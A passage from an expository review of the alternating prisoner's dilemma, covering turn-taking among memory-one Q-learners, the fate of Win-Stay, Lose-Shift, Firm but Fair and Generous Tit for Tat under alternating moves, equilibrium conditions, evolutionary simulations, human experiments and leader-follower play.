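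For Q-learners with a memory of one round, turn-taking has a weakness. No pair of deterministic strategies that produces it can be a fixed point, except when two actions are exactly tied. The difficulty arises when a player defects although it is its turn to cooperate, so that both defect. There are three possibilities for the next round:

- If both defect again, either could do better by cooperating alone, since this would restart the turns.
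- If both cooperate, either could do better by defecting, since it would earn T and the turns would restart.
- If only one cooperates, the other gets to exploit it. That player can therefore skip its own turn to cooperate, earn P instead of S, and still receive T in the next round.

With one round of memory, the players cannot tell who skipped a turn, so they cannot punish only that player. Q-learners might still take turns if they stop exploring before they discover this. For example, two Tit for Tat players take turns forever if one starts by cooperating and the other by defecting. In Kasberger and colleagues' game with R = 32, taking turns earns an average of 31 a round, almost as much as cooperation. At γ = 0.95, 17% of the less exploratory learners used Tit for Tat, so some of the cooperation recorded there may have been turn-taking.

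## What happens when players take turns deciding?

In the games so far, both players choose at the same moment. But people and animals often help each other at different times, because one needs help today and the other will need it another day. In the alternating game, only one player decides at a time. (This is different from players taking turns exploiting each other.) The payoffs can be the same as in the simultaneous game, but Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which often sustains cooperation between learners that move simultaneously, works badly when moves alternate.

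### The leader decides for both

Nowak and Sigmund (1994), in *The alternating prisoner's dilemma*, studied a game in which players swap the roles of donor and recipient. Only one player, the leader, chooses on each move. If the leader cooperates, it loses c and the other player gains b, with b greater than c. If the leader defects, neither payoff changes.

El-Sedy (2003), in *The Adaptive Dynamics For The Randomly Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, uses "leader" in this sense, for whichever player has the turn. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, use it for the player who goes first in every pair of moves, so the leader never changes.

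In *Cooperation and Coordination in the Turn-Taking Dilemma*, Neill's clearest natural example of alternating moves is the vampire bat. A bat that has fed well can give blood to a hungry companion, which may return the favour on another night. Neill contrasts the bats with sticklebacks, small fish that swim towards a predator in pairs to inspect it. Either fish can lag behind and leave the other with most of the risk, and both choose at the same time. McAvoy and Hauert (2017), in *Autocratic strategies for alternating games*, point out that the fish may instead be reacting to each other in quick succession.

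### Two moves add up to a Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose A leads on one move and B leads on the next. The table adds up what each player gets from both moves.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | b − c | b − c |
| Cooperate | Defect | −c | b |
| Defect | Cooperate | b | −c |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of the donation game, so T + S = R + P.

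The equality does not depend on defection being worth nothing. El-Sedy starts from four arbitrary payoffs. Say that the leader earns u by cooperating and v by defecting, and that the other player then receives w or z. Over two moves, R = u + w, S = u + z, T = v + w and P = v + z. T + S and R + P are then both the sum of all four numbers. If v is greater than u, and the leader's cooperation costs it less than the other player gains, the totals also satisfy T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. (Balabanova and colleagues print the equality as R + T = S + P, but their own definitions give T + S = R + P.)

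The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not satisfy the equality, so they cannot result from assigning payoffs to single moves. Marcus Frean, in *The prisoner's dilemma without synchrony* (1994), avoided this restriction by assigning payoffs to pairs of moves instead. McAvoy and Hauert chose single moves because pairs are hard to define if one player can move several times in a row.

If the discount factor γ applies to each move, the player who moves first loses c now and gains b one move later, so its payoff for mutual cooperation is γb − c. With b = 3 and c = 1, this exceeds the payoff of zero for mutual defection only if γ is greater than 1/3. With a smaller γ, the player would prefer mutual defection, and the two moves would not form a Prisoner's Dilemma for it.

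### What each player knows

Since the totals match those of a simultaneous donation game, any difference in play must come from the information that players act on. In the simultaneous game, both players look back at the same round. When they alternate, each player sees the other's latest move before deciding, so it acts on newer information than the other had when making that move.

Players can alternate strictly, swapping the lead after every move, or randomly, with the leader drawn at random each time. Under random alternation, one player may lead several times in a row. El-Sedy gives both players an equal chance of leading. McAvoy and Hauert also allow unequal chances, which suit cases such as grooming among male chimpanzees, where subordinates groom dominant males more often than dominant males groom them.

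| Game | Who decides | What a memory-one player acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Both players | Both players' moves in the last round |
| Strict alternation | Each player in turn | Its own last move and the other's reply |
| Random alternation | A player picked by chance | The last move and who made it |

Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, stress that under strict alternation the two players no longer share a "last round". Each player looks at the two most recent moves, and these pairs overlap but are never the same. If A makes the odd-numbered moves, for example, A looks at moves 1 and 2 before move 3, and B looks at moves 2 and 3 before move 4.

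A memory-one strategy still consists of four probabilities under random alternation, but they have different meanings. A player may have just cooperated (p₁), received cooperation (p₂), defected (p₃) or received a defection (p₄), and each p is its chance of cooperating next. El-Sedy calculated when slightly more cooperation would pay in a population where everyone uses the same strategy. If the game never ends, the condition is

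(p₁ − p₃) + (b/c)(p₂ − p₄) > 2

The term p₂ − p₄ measures how strongly a player's next move depends on the other player's last move. For players who always cooperate, the left side of the condition is zero, so each would gain by cooperating less. Players who defect only after receiving a defection have p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = 1 and p₄ = 0, so the condition becomes b > 2c. With b = 3 and c = 1, these players could forgive up to a third of the defections they receive without making defection profitable.

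### One mistake between two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players

Two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players have been cooperating when player A defects by mistake. Sigmund (1998) explains in *The Social Life of Automata* that in the simultaneous game, they return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection.

Under strict alternation, a Win-Stay, Lose-Shift player cooperates only if the last two moves match. The table shows how three kinds of pairs play after the same mistake, assuming that A knows it defected.

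| Move | Leader | Both play Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Both play Firm but Fair | Both play Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D (mistake) | D (mistake) | D (mistake) |
| 2 | B | D | D | D |
| 3 | A | C | C | D |
| 4 | B | D | C | D |
| 5 | A | D | C | D |
| 6 | B | C | C | D |
| 7 | A | D | C | D |
| 8 | B | D | C | D |
| 9 | A | C | C | D |

The Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players repeat D, D, C until another mistake occurs, so each cooperates on one in three of its moves. With b = 3 and c = 1, each earns an average of 2/3 for every two moves, compared with 2 before the mistake.

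Recovery fails at move 4. After two matching defections, A cooperates at move 3, as it would in the simultaneous game, where B would have cooperated in the same round. In the alternating game, B moves after A has cooperated. The last two moves now differ, so B defects again, because its previous defection exploited a cooperator, which the rule treats as a win.

Firm but Fair players defect only after cooperating with a defector, so B defects at move 2. A defected on its last turn, so it cooperates at move 3 despite B's retaliation. B also defected on its last turn, so it cooperates at move 4. The pair has returned to cooperation after one mistaken defection and one deliberate one.

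Firm but Fair repairs mistakes when moves alternate but not when they are simultaneous, and the opposite is true of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. If one of two Firm but Fair players defects by mistake in the simultaneous game, the exploited player defects in the next round while the other cooperates. They then swap roles every round until there is another mistake.

### Mistakes that players do not notice

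*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) assumes that players do not notice their own mistakes. A therefore responds to B's defection as if A had cooperated at move 1. Two Firm but Fair players (called Forgivers in the paper) need one more move to recover, and the sequence becomes D, D, D and then steady cooperation. Two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players fall into the same cycle as before, one move later.

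Zagorsky and colleagues calculated what pairs earn if each player makes 100 moves and 5% of moves are mistakes, with b = 3 and c = 1. If both players cooperated on every move, each would earn 200. When both players use the same strategy, their average payoff divided by 200 equals the share of moves on which they cooperate.

| Strategy of both players | Average payoff | Share of moves that are cooperative |
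|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 190.0 | 95% |
| Firm but Fair | 174.8 | 87% |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 106.5 | 53% |
| Tit for Tat | 104.5 | 52% |
| Grim | 28.1 | 14% |
| Always Defect | 10.0 | 5% |

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players cooperate on more than a third of their moves because they begin by cooperating and a second mistake can end the cycle that the first one started. A Win-Stay, Lose-Shift player earns much more with a Tit for Tat player than with another Win-Stay, Lose-Shift player, because the mixed pair corrects mistakes. In that pair, the Win-Stay, Lose-Shift player earns 162 and the Tit for Tat player earns 177.

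### Why reactive strategies earn the same in both games

Nowak and Sigmund found that whether players move simultaneously or alternately does not affect the overall payoffs of reactive strategies, although it can change the sequence of moves. For example, after one mistake, two Tit for Tat players both defect on every move in the alternating game. In the simultaneous game, they take turns defecting, so half of their moves are still cooperative.

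Reactive players ignore their own last moves, so in the simultaneous game A's move in round 2 depends only on B's move in round 1, and B's move in round 3 depends only on A's move in round 2. This chain contains half of all the moves, and the other half form a second chain that starts with A's move in round 1. The chains don't affect each other, and each is a strictly alternating game. If two Tit for Tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, all later moves in that chain are defections, while the players continue to cooperate in the other chain.

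In a donation game every move has its own payoffs, so a player's average payoff over the two chains equals its payoff in an alternating game. The simultaneous and alternating games differ after a single mistake, but the difference disappears over a long game, and two Tit for Tat players cooperate half the time in both. In the alternating game, they spend long periods in full cooperation and equally long ones in full defection, because a mistake can switch them either way.

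Suppose two players use the same reactive strategy and cooperate with probability p after the other's cooperation and q after its defection. The long-run share of cooperative moves is

q / (1 − p + q)

With 5% mistakes, Tit for Tat cooperates with probability p = 0.95 after the other player cooperates and q = 0.05 after the other player defects, so two such players cooperate on 50% of moves. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) cites a formula for the best level of forgiveness in Generous Tit for Tat. For a donation game with benefit b = 3 and cost c = 1, the formula gives 1 − c/b = 2/3. With 5% mistakes, q becomes 0.65 and the players cooperate on 93% of moves, whether or not they alternate.

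Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and Firm but Fair players also look at their own last moves, which links the two chains. So the argument does not apply to them, and their payoffs depend on the timing of the moves.

The equality may help to explain why an earlier paper, Boyd's (1988) *Is the repeated prisoner's dilemma a good model of reciprocal altruism*, found that a sequential version of the game shares the essential properties of the version Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton had studied. Their best-known results concern Tit for Tat and Always Defect, which are both reactive. Nowak and Sigmund allowed a wider range of strategies and concluded that the alternating and simultaneous games are very different.

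### Which strategies evolve

Nowak and Sigmund's evolutionary results come from selection in a population, not from individual learning. Each player has a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more than average become more common in the next generation. Occasionally, a few players with a new, randomly chosen strategy join the population.

Brembs describes how Nowak and Sigmund had earlier used this method for the simultaneous game. Each of 40 runs began with players who cooperated half the time after every outcome, and a new strategy appeared about once in 100 generations. In more than 80% of the runs, a strategy close to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift took over. Nowak and Sigmund (1993, *Nature*) attributed this success to two advantages over Tit for Tat. Players who use Win-Stay, Lose-Shift can correct occasional mistakes, and they exploit partners who always cooperate. This exploitation protects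 the population by keeping unconditional cooperators from spreading and becoming easy victims for defectors.

When players alternate, pairs of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players no longer recover from mistakes, but the strategy still exploits players who always cooperate. In Zagorsky and colleagues' calculations, it earns 231 against such a player, who gets 67. In the 1994 study, the trend was towards Generous Tit for Tat. Nowak and Sigmund found that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift can succeed in the alternating game only if players remember more of their past encounters.

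Generous Tit for Tat suits both games because its players forgive at random, which ends a chain of retaliation regardless of the order of moves. Brembs also describes a simulation of the simultaneous game with 100 reactive strategies, one of them close to Tit for Tat. Strategies close to Always Defect spread first by exploiting generous players. Once few generous players remained, the strategy close to Tit for Tat took over, and Generous Tit for Tat then replaced it. With donation payoffs and long games, the same succession should occur under strict alternation, since reactive strategies earn the same in both games.

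According to Zagorsky and colleagues, a strategy close to Firm but Fair won earlier simulations of strict alternation, apparently Nowak and Sigmund's own. This qualifies the 1994 result, since Generous Tit for Tat may describe the trend in the alternating game as a whole better than the winner under strict alternation. The two strategies are similar. Players using either one cooperate after mutual cooperation and after exploiting the other player, and may also cooperate after mutual defection. The main difference is how players respond when they cooperated and the other player defected. Firm but Fair players always defect in response, while Generous Tit for Tat players sometimes cooperate.

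Frean's simulations, published in the same year, also favoured Firm but Fair, which Frean named. Neill cites this work as evidence that strategies which do well in one game may do poorly in the other. Frean assigned payoffs to pairs of moves, so Firm but Fair's advantage does not seem to depend on Nowak and Sigmund's way of assigning them.

Zagorsky and colleagues later tested 26 simple deterministic strategies under strict alternation. They started from 10,000 random mixtures of these strategies and followed each with the replicator equation. With b = 3, c = 1 and 5% mistakes, 77% of the mixtures ended in a stable cooperative group in which 83% of players used Firm but Fair and only 0.4% used Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Another 18% ended with Grim and 5% with Always Defect. The share that ended in a group led by Firm but Fair rose from 33% at b = 2 to 93% at b = 5. Generous Tit for Tat could not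 appear in this study, because none of the 26 strategies involves chance. The study therefore supports the finding that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift does badly, but it cannot show whether Firm but Fair would beat Generous Tit for Tat. (Which of these strategies are equilibria is a separate question.)

Selection and learning can also reach the same strategy in different ways. In the simultaneous game, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players cannot spread among players who always defect, because the defectors exploit them every second round. Sigmund explains that players using Tit for Tat or Grim must displace the defectors first. Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners reached Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in self-play without this intermediate stage, because both players changed their behaviour at the same time. A strategy's success under selection is therefore weak evidence about whether Q-learners would find it when moves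 alternate.

### Experiments with people

Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in *Human Cooperation in the Simultaneous and the Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, had people play both games. According to the website Frozen Evolution, the players were 58 first-year biology students at the University of Bern who played repeatedly for money and did not know the theory.

Wedekind and Milinski classed 30% of the students as playing something like Generous Tit for Tat and 70% as Pavlovian, meaning close to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. The students were consistent across the two games. The Pavlovian players earned more in the simultaneous game, and the others earned more in the alternating one. These payoffs agree with the 1994 theory, but most students did not adopt the strategy that suited the alternating game.

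The high share of Pavlovian players seems to conflict with the findings of Kasberger and colleagues, who detected no human use of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in the simultaneous game. This may be partly because Wedekind and Milinski classified every player as either Pavlovian or Generous Tit for Tat, while Kasberger and colleagues also considered strategies such as Grim. After exploiting a cooperator, a Generous Tit for Tat player returns to cooperation, while Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and Grim players defect again. A Grim player could therefore be classified as Pavlovian when the only alternative is Generous Tit for Tat.

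The students' strategies were also more complicated than simple Generous Tit for Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. They used information from several earlier rounds and did better than players following either simple strategy would have. Remembering more rounds may have helped the Pavlovian players in the alternating game, where Nowak and Sigmund had found that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift needs a longer memory.

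In a later experiment, Ghidoni and Suetens (2020) used a related game in which both players act in every round, but one moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. People cooperated about 40 percentage points more often than in the simultaneous game when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate, but the order of moves made little difference when the incentives were very low or very high. The conditions for cooperation in equilibrium are the same in both games, so Ghidoni and Suetens attribute the increase to less uncertainty about what the other player will do. If the same player always goes first, players decide in the same order as in strict alternation, so deciding in turn can help people cooperate even though it stops Win-Stay, Lose-Shift from correcting mistakes.

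## Which strategies sustain cooperation when moves alternate?

When players take turns, Generous Tit for Tat and Firm but Fair do well in simulated populations, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift does badly. But success in a simulation depends on which strategies compete, so we can't infer from it which strategies are equilibria. Park and colleagues determined which memory-one strategies are equilibria in the strictly alternating donation game, assuming that the game never ends and that players don't discount later payoffs. The same strategies sustain cooperation as in the simultaneous game if players never make mistakes, but if they do, a cooperative equilibrium requires them to decide partly at random whether to forgive.

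### Why a player can ignore its own last move

Suppose player A is about to move against player B, who uses a memory-one strategy. B's next move will depend only on B's own last move and the move A is about to make. A's previous move can no longer influence anything B does, so A loses nothing by looking only at B's last move.

In the simultaneous game, unlike in the alternating game, A's last move affects B's next one, because both players choose at the same time and look back at the same round.

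When moves alternate, A only needs to distinguish whether B's last move was to cooperate or defect, and has two possible actions in each case. That leaves four deterministic rules: Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat, and Anti-Tit for Tat (doing the opposite of B's last move). One of these is always a best reply, even if A could remember much more. A strategy is therefore a Nash equilibrium if none of the four rules earns more against it than it earns against itself. The equivalent test for the simultaneous game without discounting needs 11 rules, according to *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Pracher and Pal, 2026).

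Park and colleagues also proved the stronger result that any memory-one player can switch to a reactive strategy without changing either player's payoff. Its new chance of cooperating after the other player cooperates is the average of its old chances after CC and after DC, weighted by how often each occurs. For example, a player that always cooperates after CC, cooperates half the time after DC, and meets CC three times as often as DC can instead cooperate 87.5% of the time whenever the other player has just cooperated.

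### Equilibria without mistakes

The table shows the test results for b = 3 and c = 1, with players who start by cooperating. Each entry is a player's average payoff over two moves. Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat share a column because both keep cooperation going.

| Other player's strategy | Always Cooperate or Tit for Tat | Always Defect | Anti-Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 2 | 0 | 1 |
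| Grim | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Firm but Fair | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Generous Tit for Tat, forgiving 2/3 of defections | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always Cooperate | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Of the strategies considered, only Always Cooperate fails to sustain cooperation, since a player can earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting against it. Generous Tit for Tat only just sustains it, because every reply to it earns 2. If players forgave any more often, defecting would earn more than cooperating.

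In general, write p(CD) for the chance of cooperating after CD (own move first), and so on. A strategy sustains full cooperation in equilibrium if p(CC) = 1 and

p(CD) ≤ 1 − p(DD) × c / (b − c)

p(CD) ≤ 1 − p(DC) × c / b

The upper condition makes Always Defect unprofitable, and the lower one makes Anti-Tit for Tat unprofitable. Both limit how readily a player can keep cooperating after being exploited. Tit for Tat and Grim satisfy them for any b greater than c, while Firm but Fair and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift satisfy them only when b is at least 2c. The same conditions apply in the simultaneous game, but that game has one extra class of equilibria, in which players cooperate in one round and defect in the next. Park and colleagues showed that such equilibria cannot occur between memory-one players who alternate moves.

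Tit for Tat passes this test for a Nash equilibrium, although it was not a fixed point for Q-learners. A Nash equilibrium has to prescribe the better action only in situations that arise during play, whereas a fixed point has to do so in every situation. Two Tit for Tat players who never make mistakes never have to respond to a defection.

### Mistakes force players to randomise

Now suppose each player has a small probability e of doing the opposite of what it intends. Every situation then arises eventually, so the strategy has to prescribe a best action in all of them. This rules out most strategies in the table, because a player's own last move doesn't affect which action is best.

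After the other player defects, cooperating and defecting must be equally good. If cooperating were strictly better, a player would have to cooperate after both CD and DD, and defectors could exploit it without limit. If defecting were strictly better, the player would have to defect after both, as Tit for Tat does. But against Tit for Tat, a player who has just seen a defection does better by cooperating. With b = 3, c = 1 and e = 0.02, cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 1 but raises the expected benefit from the other's next move by 0.96 × 3 = 2.88.

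A player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting only if cooperating brings back exactly the payoff c it gives up. To do that, it must raise the other player's chance of cooperating next time by about c/b, or one third, where b is the benefit a player receives when the other cooperates. If the other player always cooperates after cooperation, it must therefore still cooperate about two thirds of the time after a defection, which no deterministic strategy can do.

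Firm but Fair fails because a player using it who has just defected will cooperate next, whatever the other player does in between. The other player then has no reason to cooperate first, but the strategy requires it to do so after mutual defection. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift fails because it prescribes different actions after CC and DC, although the player faces the same prospects in both situations.

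Park and colleagues' exact conditions are

p(CC) = p(DC) = 1

p(CD) ≤ 1 − c / [(1 − 2e)b]

p(DD) = [(1 − 2e)(b + e c p(CD)) − c] / [(1 − 2e)(b + e c)]

Such strategies exist only if e is below (1 − c/b)/2, which is one third for b = 3 and c = 1. They form a line from Generous Tit for Tat to Stochastic Firm but Fair, whose players never cooperate after being exploited but sometimes do after mutual defection. The table gives the values from these formulas for e = 0.02 and the resulting share of cooperative moves when both players use the same strategy.

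| | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous Tit for Tat | 1 | 0.653 | 1 | 0.653 | 97% |
| Stochastic Firm but Fair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.648 | 95% |

Along the whole line, p(DD) stays between 0.648 and 0.653, so players have almost no freedom in how they respond to mutual defection, though they have a lot in how they respond to being exploited. For comparison, two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players would cooperate on only half of their moves at this error rate.

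### Cooperation without a stable strategy

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, any small group that does something else earns less. In the alternating game with mistakes, none of the cooperative equilibria is evolutionarily stable. They require cooperating and defecting to earn the same after a defection, so a newcomer who always forgives or never forgives earns just as much as everyone else. Players using Always Cooperate can therefore become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. In the simultaneous game, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is evolutionarily stable if b is more than 2c and mistakes are rare enough.

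Park (2023), in the dissertation *The evolution of human cognition*, adds that when players make mistakes, Always Defect is the only evolutionarily stable memory-one strategy in the alternating game. Park also extends the argument about ignoring one's own last move to longer memories. A player who remembers at least as much as its opponent can switch to a strategy with less memory than the opponent's without changing either player's payoff.

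If using memory lowers a player's payoff even slightly, it follows that a newcomer to any population whose members use some memory could manage with less and earn more. This advantage favours ever shorter memories, until players ignore the past altogether and Always Defect becomes the best choice. Park proved that Always Defect is the only Nash equilibrium when memory lowers payoffs in this way. The proof requires that mutations can produce any finite-memory strategy, including one with exactly the right probabilities, which is a demanding assumption for real organisms.

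A mixed population can be stable even if no single strategy is. Zagorsky and colleagues found such a population, a cooperative group led by Firm but Fair. Firm but Fair is not evolutionarily stable alone, since Tit for Tat earns slightly more against it (178) than Firm but Fair earns against itself (175). But Tit for Tat players do badly against each other, so Tit for Tat stays at 4% of the group.

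Strategies that end up always cooperating make up another 13%. They also do well against Firm but Fair, but the few remaining Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players exploit them, which limits their numbers. Here, differences between players partly replace the randomising in Park and colleagues' equilibria.

Zagorsky and colleagues also derived the condition under which Always Defect cannot spread among Firm but Fair players in a game that never ends:

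b/c > (2 + e − e²) / (1 − 2e)

The limit on b is 2 without mistakes and about 2.3 with 5% mistakes. At b = 2, which is below the limit with mistakes, Grim replaced both the unconditional cooperators and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in the cooperative group, and shared the population with Firm but Fair and Tit for Tat.

When Zagorsky and colleagues added mutation, Grim took over populations of pure defectors, while populations led by Grim or by Firm but Fair survived. More frequent mistakes increased the share of unconditional cooperators within the cooperative group but could make a population much less likely to reach cooperation.

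### Simulated populations

Park and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players, all defectors at first, to see how much the lack of a stable strategy matters. From time to time, a player compared its payoff with another player's and was more likely to copy that player's strategy if it earned more. Each simulation also introduced at least ten million new strategies, drawn at random from the full range of memory-one strategies.

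The alternating and simultaneous games produced almost the same amount of cooperation without mistakes, but the alternating game consistently produced less at a 2% error rate. The gap was widest at intermediate values of b/c and of the error rate. Cooperation evolved in neither game when benefits were small and mistakes frequent, and in both when benefits were large and mistakes rare.

The evolved strategies were close to the predicted ones. In those whose users cooperated with each other at least 80% of the time, a player nearly always cooperated after the other player did, and cooperated about two thirds of the time after mutual defection.

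The loss of cooperation was smaller than one might expect from the equilibrium analysis. Park and colleagues explain that chance eventually removes every strategy from a finite population, even an evolutionarily stable one, so the long-run level of cooperation also depends on how soon cooperative strategies reappear. When new strategies differed only slightly from existing ones, stability mattered less and the two games produced more similar results.

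They found a similar pattern for deterministic strategies with a memory of two rounds. Many of these were evolutionarily stable in the simultaneous game, and several of the stable ones were highly cooperative. In the alternating game, only Always Defect was stable over a wide range of settings. Even so, the two games produced almost the same amount of cooperation.

Game length and spatial structure affected the results more. Cooperation rarely evolved unless games lasted at least ten rounds on average. When players occupied a grid and met only their eight neighbours, simultaneous games led to uniformly cooperative populations, while in some alternating games cooperators and defectors coexisted.

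Park and colleagues also varied the order of moves. After each move, the other player moved next with probability s, so s = 1 is strict alternation and s = 1/2 is a completely random order. Players cooperated using much the same strategies in both cases, but cooperation was most likely to evolve under strict alternation and was easier to displace when turns were irregular.

Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, studied games in which the environment also changes in response to the players. They too found that acting in sequence generally inhibits cooperation, except under specific conditions where feedback from the environment offsets this effect.

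### Evolution in small steps

If mutations are small, one can calculate the direction in which a population will evolve. El-Sedy's condition for a random order of moves also covers games that may end. If γ is the chance that another move follows, slightly more cooperation pays when

(p₁ − p₃) + (b/c)(p₂ − p₄) > 2/γ

(As before, p₁ and p₃ apply after one's own cooperation and defection, and p₂ and p₄ after the other's.) If any strategy satisfies the condition, so does Tit for Tat, which under a random order means repeating the last move, whoever made it. For Tit for Tat, the condition becomes

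T − R < (R − P) × γ / [2(1 − γ)]

If both players use Tit for Tat, a single defection leads to defection on every later move. The defector saves c (equal to T − R) but loses an average of (b − c)/2, or half of R − P, on each later move. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain when T − R is small compared with R − P. With b = 3 and c = 1, sustaining it requires γ above 1/2.

Players who defect only after receiving a defection need b/c > 2/γ, which becomes b > 2c again if the game never ends. El-Sedy closes by describing the cost as twice the benefit, but the derivation requires the benefit to be the larger.

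Balabanova and colleagues did the equivalent analysis for strict alternation and found that evolution leaves two quantities unchanged:

(1 − p(CC))² + p(DC)²

(1 − p(CD))² + p(DD)²

This follows because a player's own last move is irrelevant. Cooperating is equally profitable after CC and DC, so selection pushes the probabilities of cooperating after each in the same direction, at speeds that depend on how often each situation occurs. The same is true of CD and DD.

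Suppose everyone initially cooperates half the time in every situation. If strategies change only in small steps and p(CC) rises to 1, p(DC) can rise only to about 0.71. When mistakes are rare, Park and colleagues' cooperative equilibria require both probabilities to be 1, so this population can't reach them. This restriction didn't apply in their main simulations, where a new strategy could be completely different from the old one.

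Balabanova and colleagues also found strategies at which evolution would stop with every probability strictly between 0 and 1, but their numerical calculations showed that a population slightly away from such a strategy would not settle there. They conjecture that the differences between the alternating and simultaneous games shrink as players remember more.

### Controlling the other player's payoff

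These resting points are equalizers, Park and colleagues' term for strategies that fix the other player's average payoff whatever it does. Generous Tit for Tat with two-thirds forgiveness is an equalizer, so every reply to it earned 2 in the table. If both players use equalizers, neither can gain by changing strategy, so equalizers are Nash equilibria too. The only memory-one equilibria of the alternating game are equalizers, the cooperative strategies, and a class of strategies that lead to mutual defection.

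McAvoy and Hauert studied a wider family of strategies that tie the two players' payoffs together. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player who cooperates 80% of the time after CC, 30% after CD, 50% after DC and never after DD earns exactly twice as much as the other player, whatever the other does. An opponent who always cooperates gets about 1.14 over two moves, and the player gets about 2.29. The opponent can't do better, because anything that raises its own payoff raises the other's twice as much.

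In a game that never ends, the same strategy has the same effect whether players move simultaneously or take turns. If payoffs are discounted, the probabilities differ between the two games, but the discount factor needed is the same (5/7 in this example).

When the order of moves is random, a player must also lead often enough. To earn k times the other's payoff, its share of the moves must be above

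(b + kc) / [(k + 1)(b + c)]

For k = 2, a player must lead at least 5/12 of the time, or about 42%, to keep to the two-to-one ratio. A player who leads half the time can do this, but one who leads only a third of the time has too few chances to reward and punish. So subordinate chimpanzees, who do more of the grooming, could have more control over payoffs than dominant ones.

This kind of control does not by itself sustain cooperation. If two players each enforce a payoff twice the other's, both get nothing. McAvoy and Hauert note that such extortionate strategies do poorly in evolving populations, while generous strategies, whose users never earn more than their opponents, do much better.

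### When one player always commits first

LaPorte and colleagues asked whether the equilibria of the simultaneous game remain equilibria when both players still act in every round but one, the leader, always commits before the other, the follower. Ghidoni and Suetens's experiment used a similar setup. The follower doesn't have to move later if they can reliably predict the leader's choice, for example from facial expressions.

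The second mover is in the same position as player A was against B. The first mover's next choice will depend on how the current round ends, not on earlier rounds, so the second mover needs to know only what the first mover has just done. There are again four replies to check: always cooperate, always defect, copy the first mover's current move, or do the opposite.

LaPorte and colleagues used this test for any payoffs and any discount factor. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if p(CC) = 1, both players start by cooperating, and

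(1 − p(CD))(R − P) − p(DD)(T − R) ≥ (T − R)(1 − γ)/γ

(1 − p(CD))(R − S) − p(DC)(T − R) ≥ (T − R)(1 − γ)/γ

For a donation game without discounting, these conditions are the same as Park and colleagues'. The conditions also reproduce the thresholds for Grim and for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in the simultaneous game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift fails the conditions at every γ, as before. But at γ = 0.9, a variant that returns to cooperation after mutual defection only 80% of the time would meet them, because the punishment lasts longer on average.

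LaPorte and colleagues considered five patterns of play between memory-one players who always respond the same way to a given outcome: steady cooperation, steady defection, taking turns exploiting each other, switching together between cooperation and defection, and one player always exploiting the other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, only steady cooperation, steady defection and taking turns can be equilibria. All five kinds of equilibrium still exist when one player moves first, and so do equalizers.

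LaPorte and colleagues proved that, for memory-one players, seeing the first mover's choice before responding never makes a deviation profitable if it would not be profitable in the simultaneous game. This is not obvious for a strategy that randomizes, such as Generous Tit for Tat, because a second mover could defect, see whether the first mover forgives, and only then decide what to do. The result is trivial for deterministic strategies, because an opponent who knows the strategy can already predict every move.

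With longer memories, a second mover can benefit from seeing the first mover's current move. One of their examples uses a Snowdrift game, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. The payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, S = 2.5 and P = 1. Each player cooperates until someone defects, and then cooperates with probability 3/7 until two rounds have passed without a defection. In the simultaneous game, a player who defects averages about 2.7 a round during the punishment, whatever it does, which is less than the 3 it would get from steady cooperation. When moves alternate, the second mover can defect once and then do the opposite of the first mover's move in each round. It then averages about 3.6 a round, and the punishment never ends because someone defects in every round.

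A game with more than two actions can have the same effect, even when players remember only one round. In another example, both players choose a safe action with a payoff of 0. If one deviates, the other switches at random between two risky actions. Both players earn 10 if they choose the same risky action and lose 20 if they choose different ones, so a player who has to guess loses 5 on average. A player who moves second can match the first player's action and earn 10 every time.

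Neither of these games is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but LaPorte and colleagues also found a cooperative equilibrium with three-round memory that fails in this way in the donation game. They did not need finely tuned payoffs to construct such cases. In each, the second mover provokes a random response and then exploits seeing it.

An equilibrium that still exists when moves alternate may be hard to reach. LaPorte and colleagues simulated 50 players in a donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, and varied how often one player, chosen at random, moved first. Cooperation was highest when every round was simultaneous and fell as more rounds became sequential. Second movers usually copied the first mover when few rounds were sequential, but tended to defect whatever the first mover did when most rounds were.

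The simulation covers only one set of parameters, and its second movers could react to the current move but not to earlier rounds. People behaved differently in Ghidoni and Suetens's experiment, where seeing the other player's move before choosing increased cooperation at intermediate incentives.

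## Would Q-learners cooperate if moves alternated?

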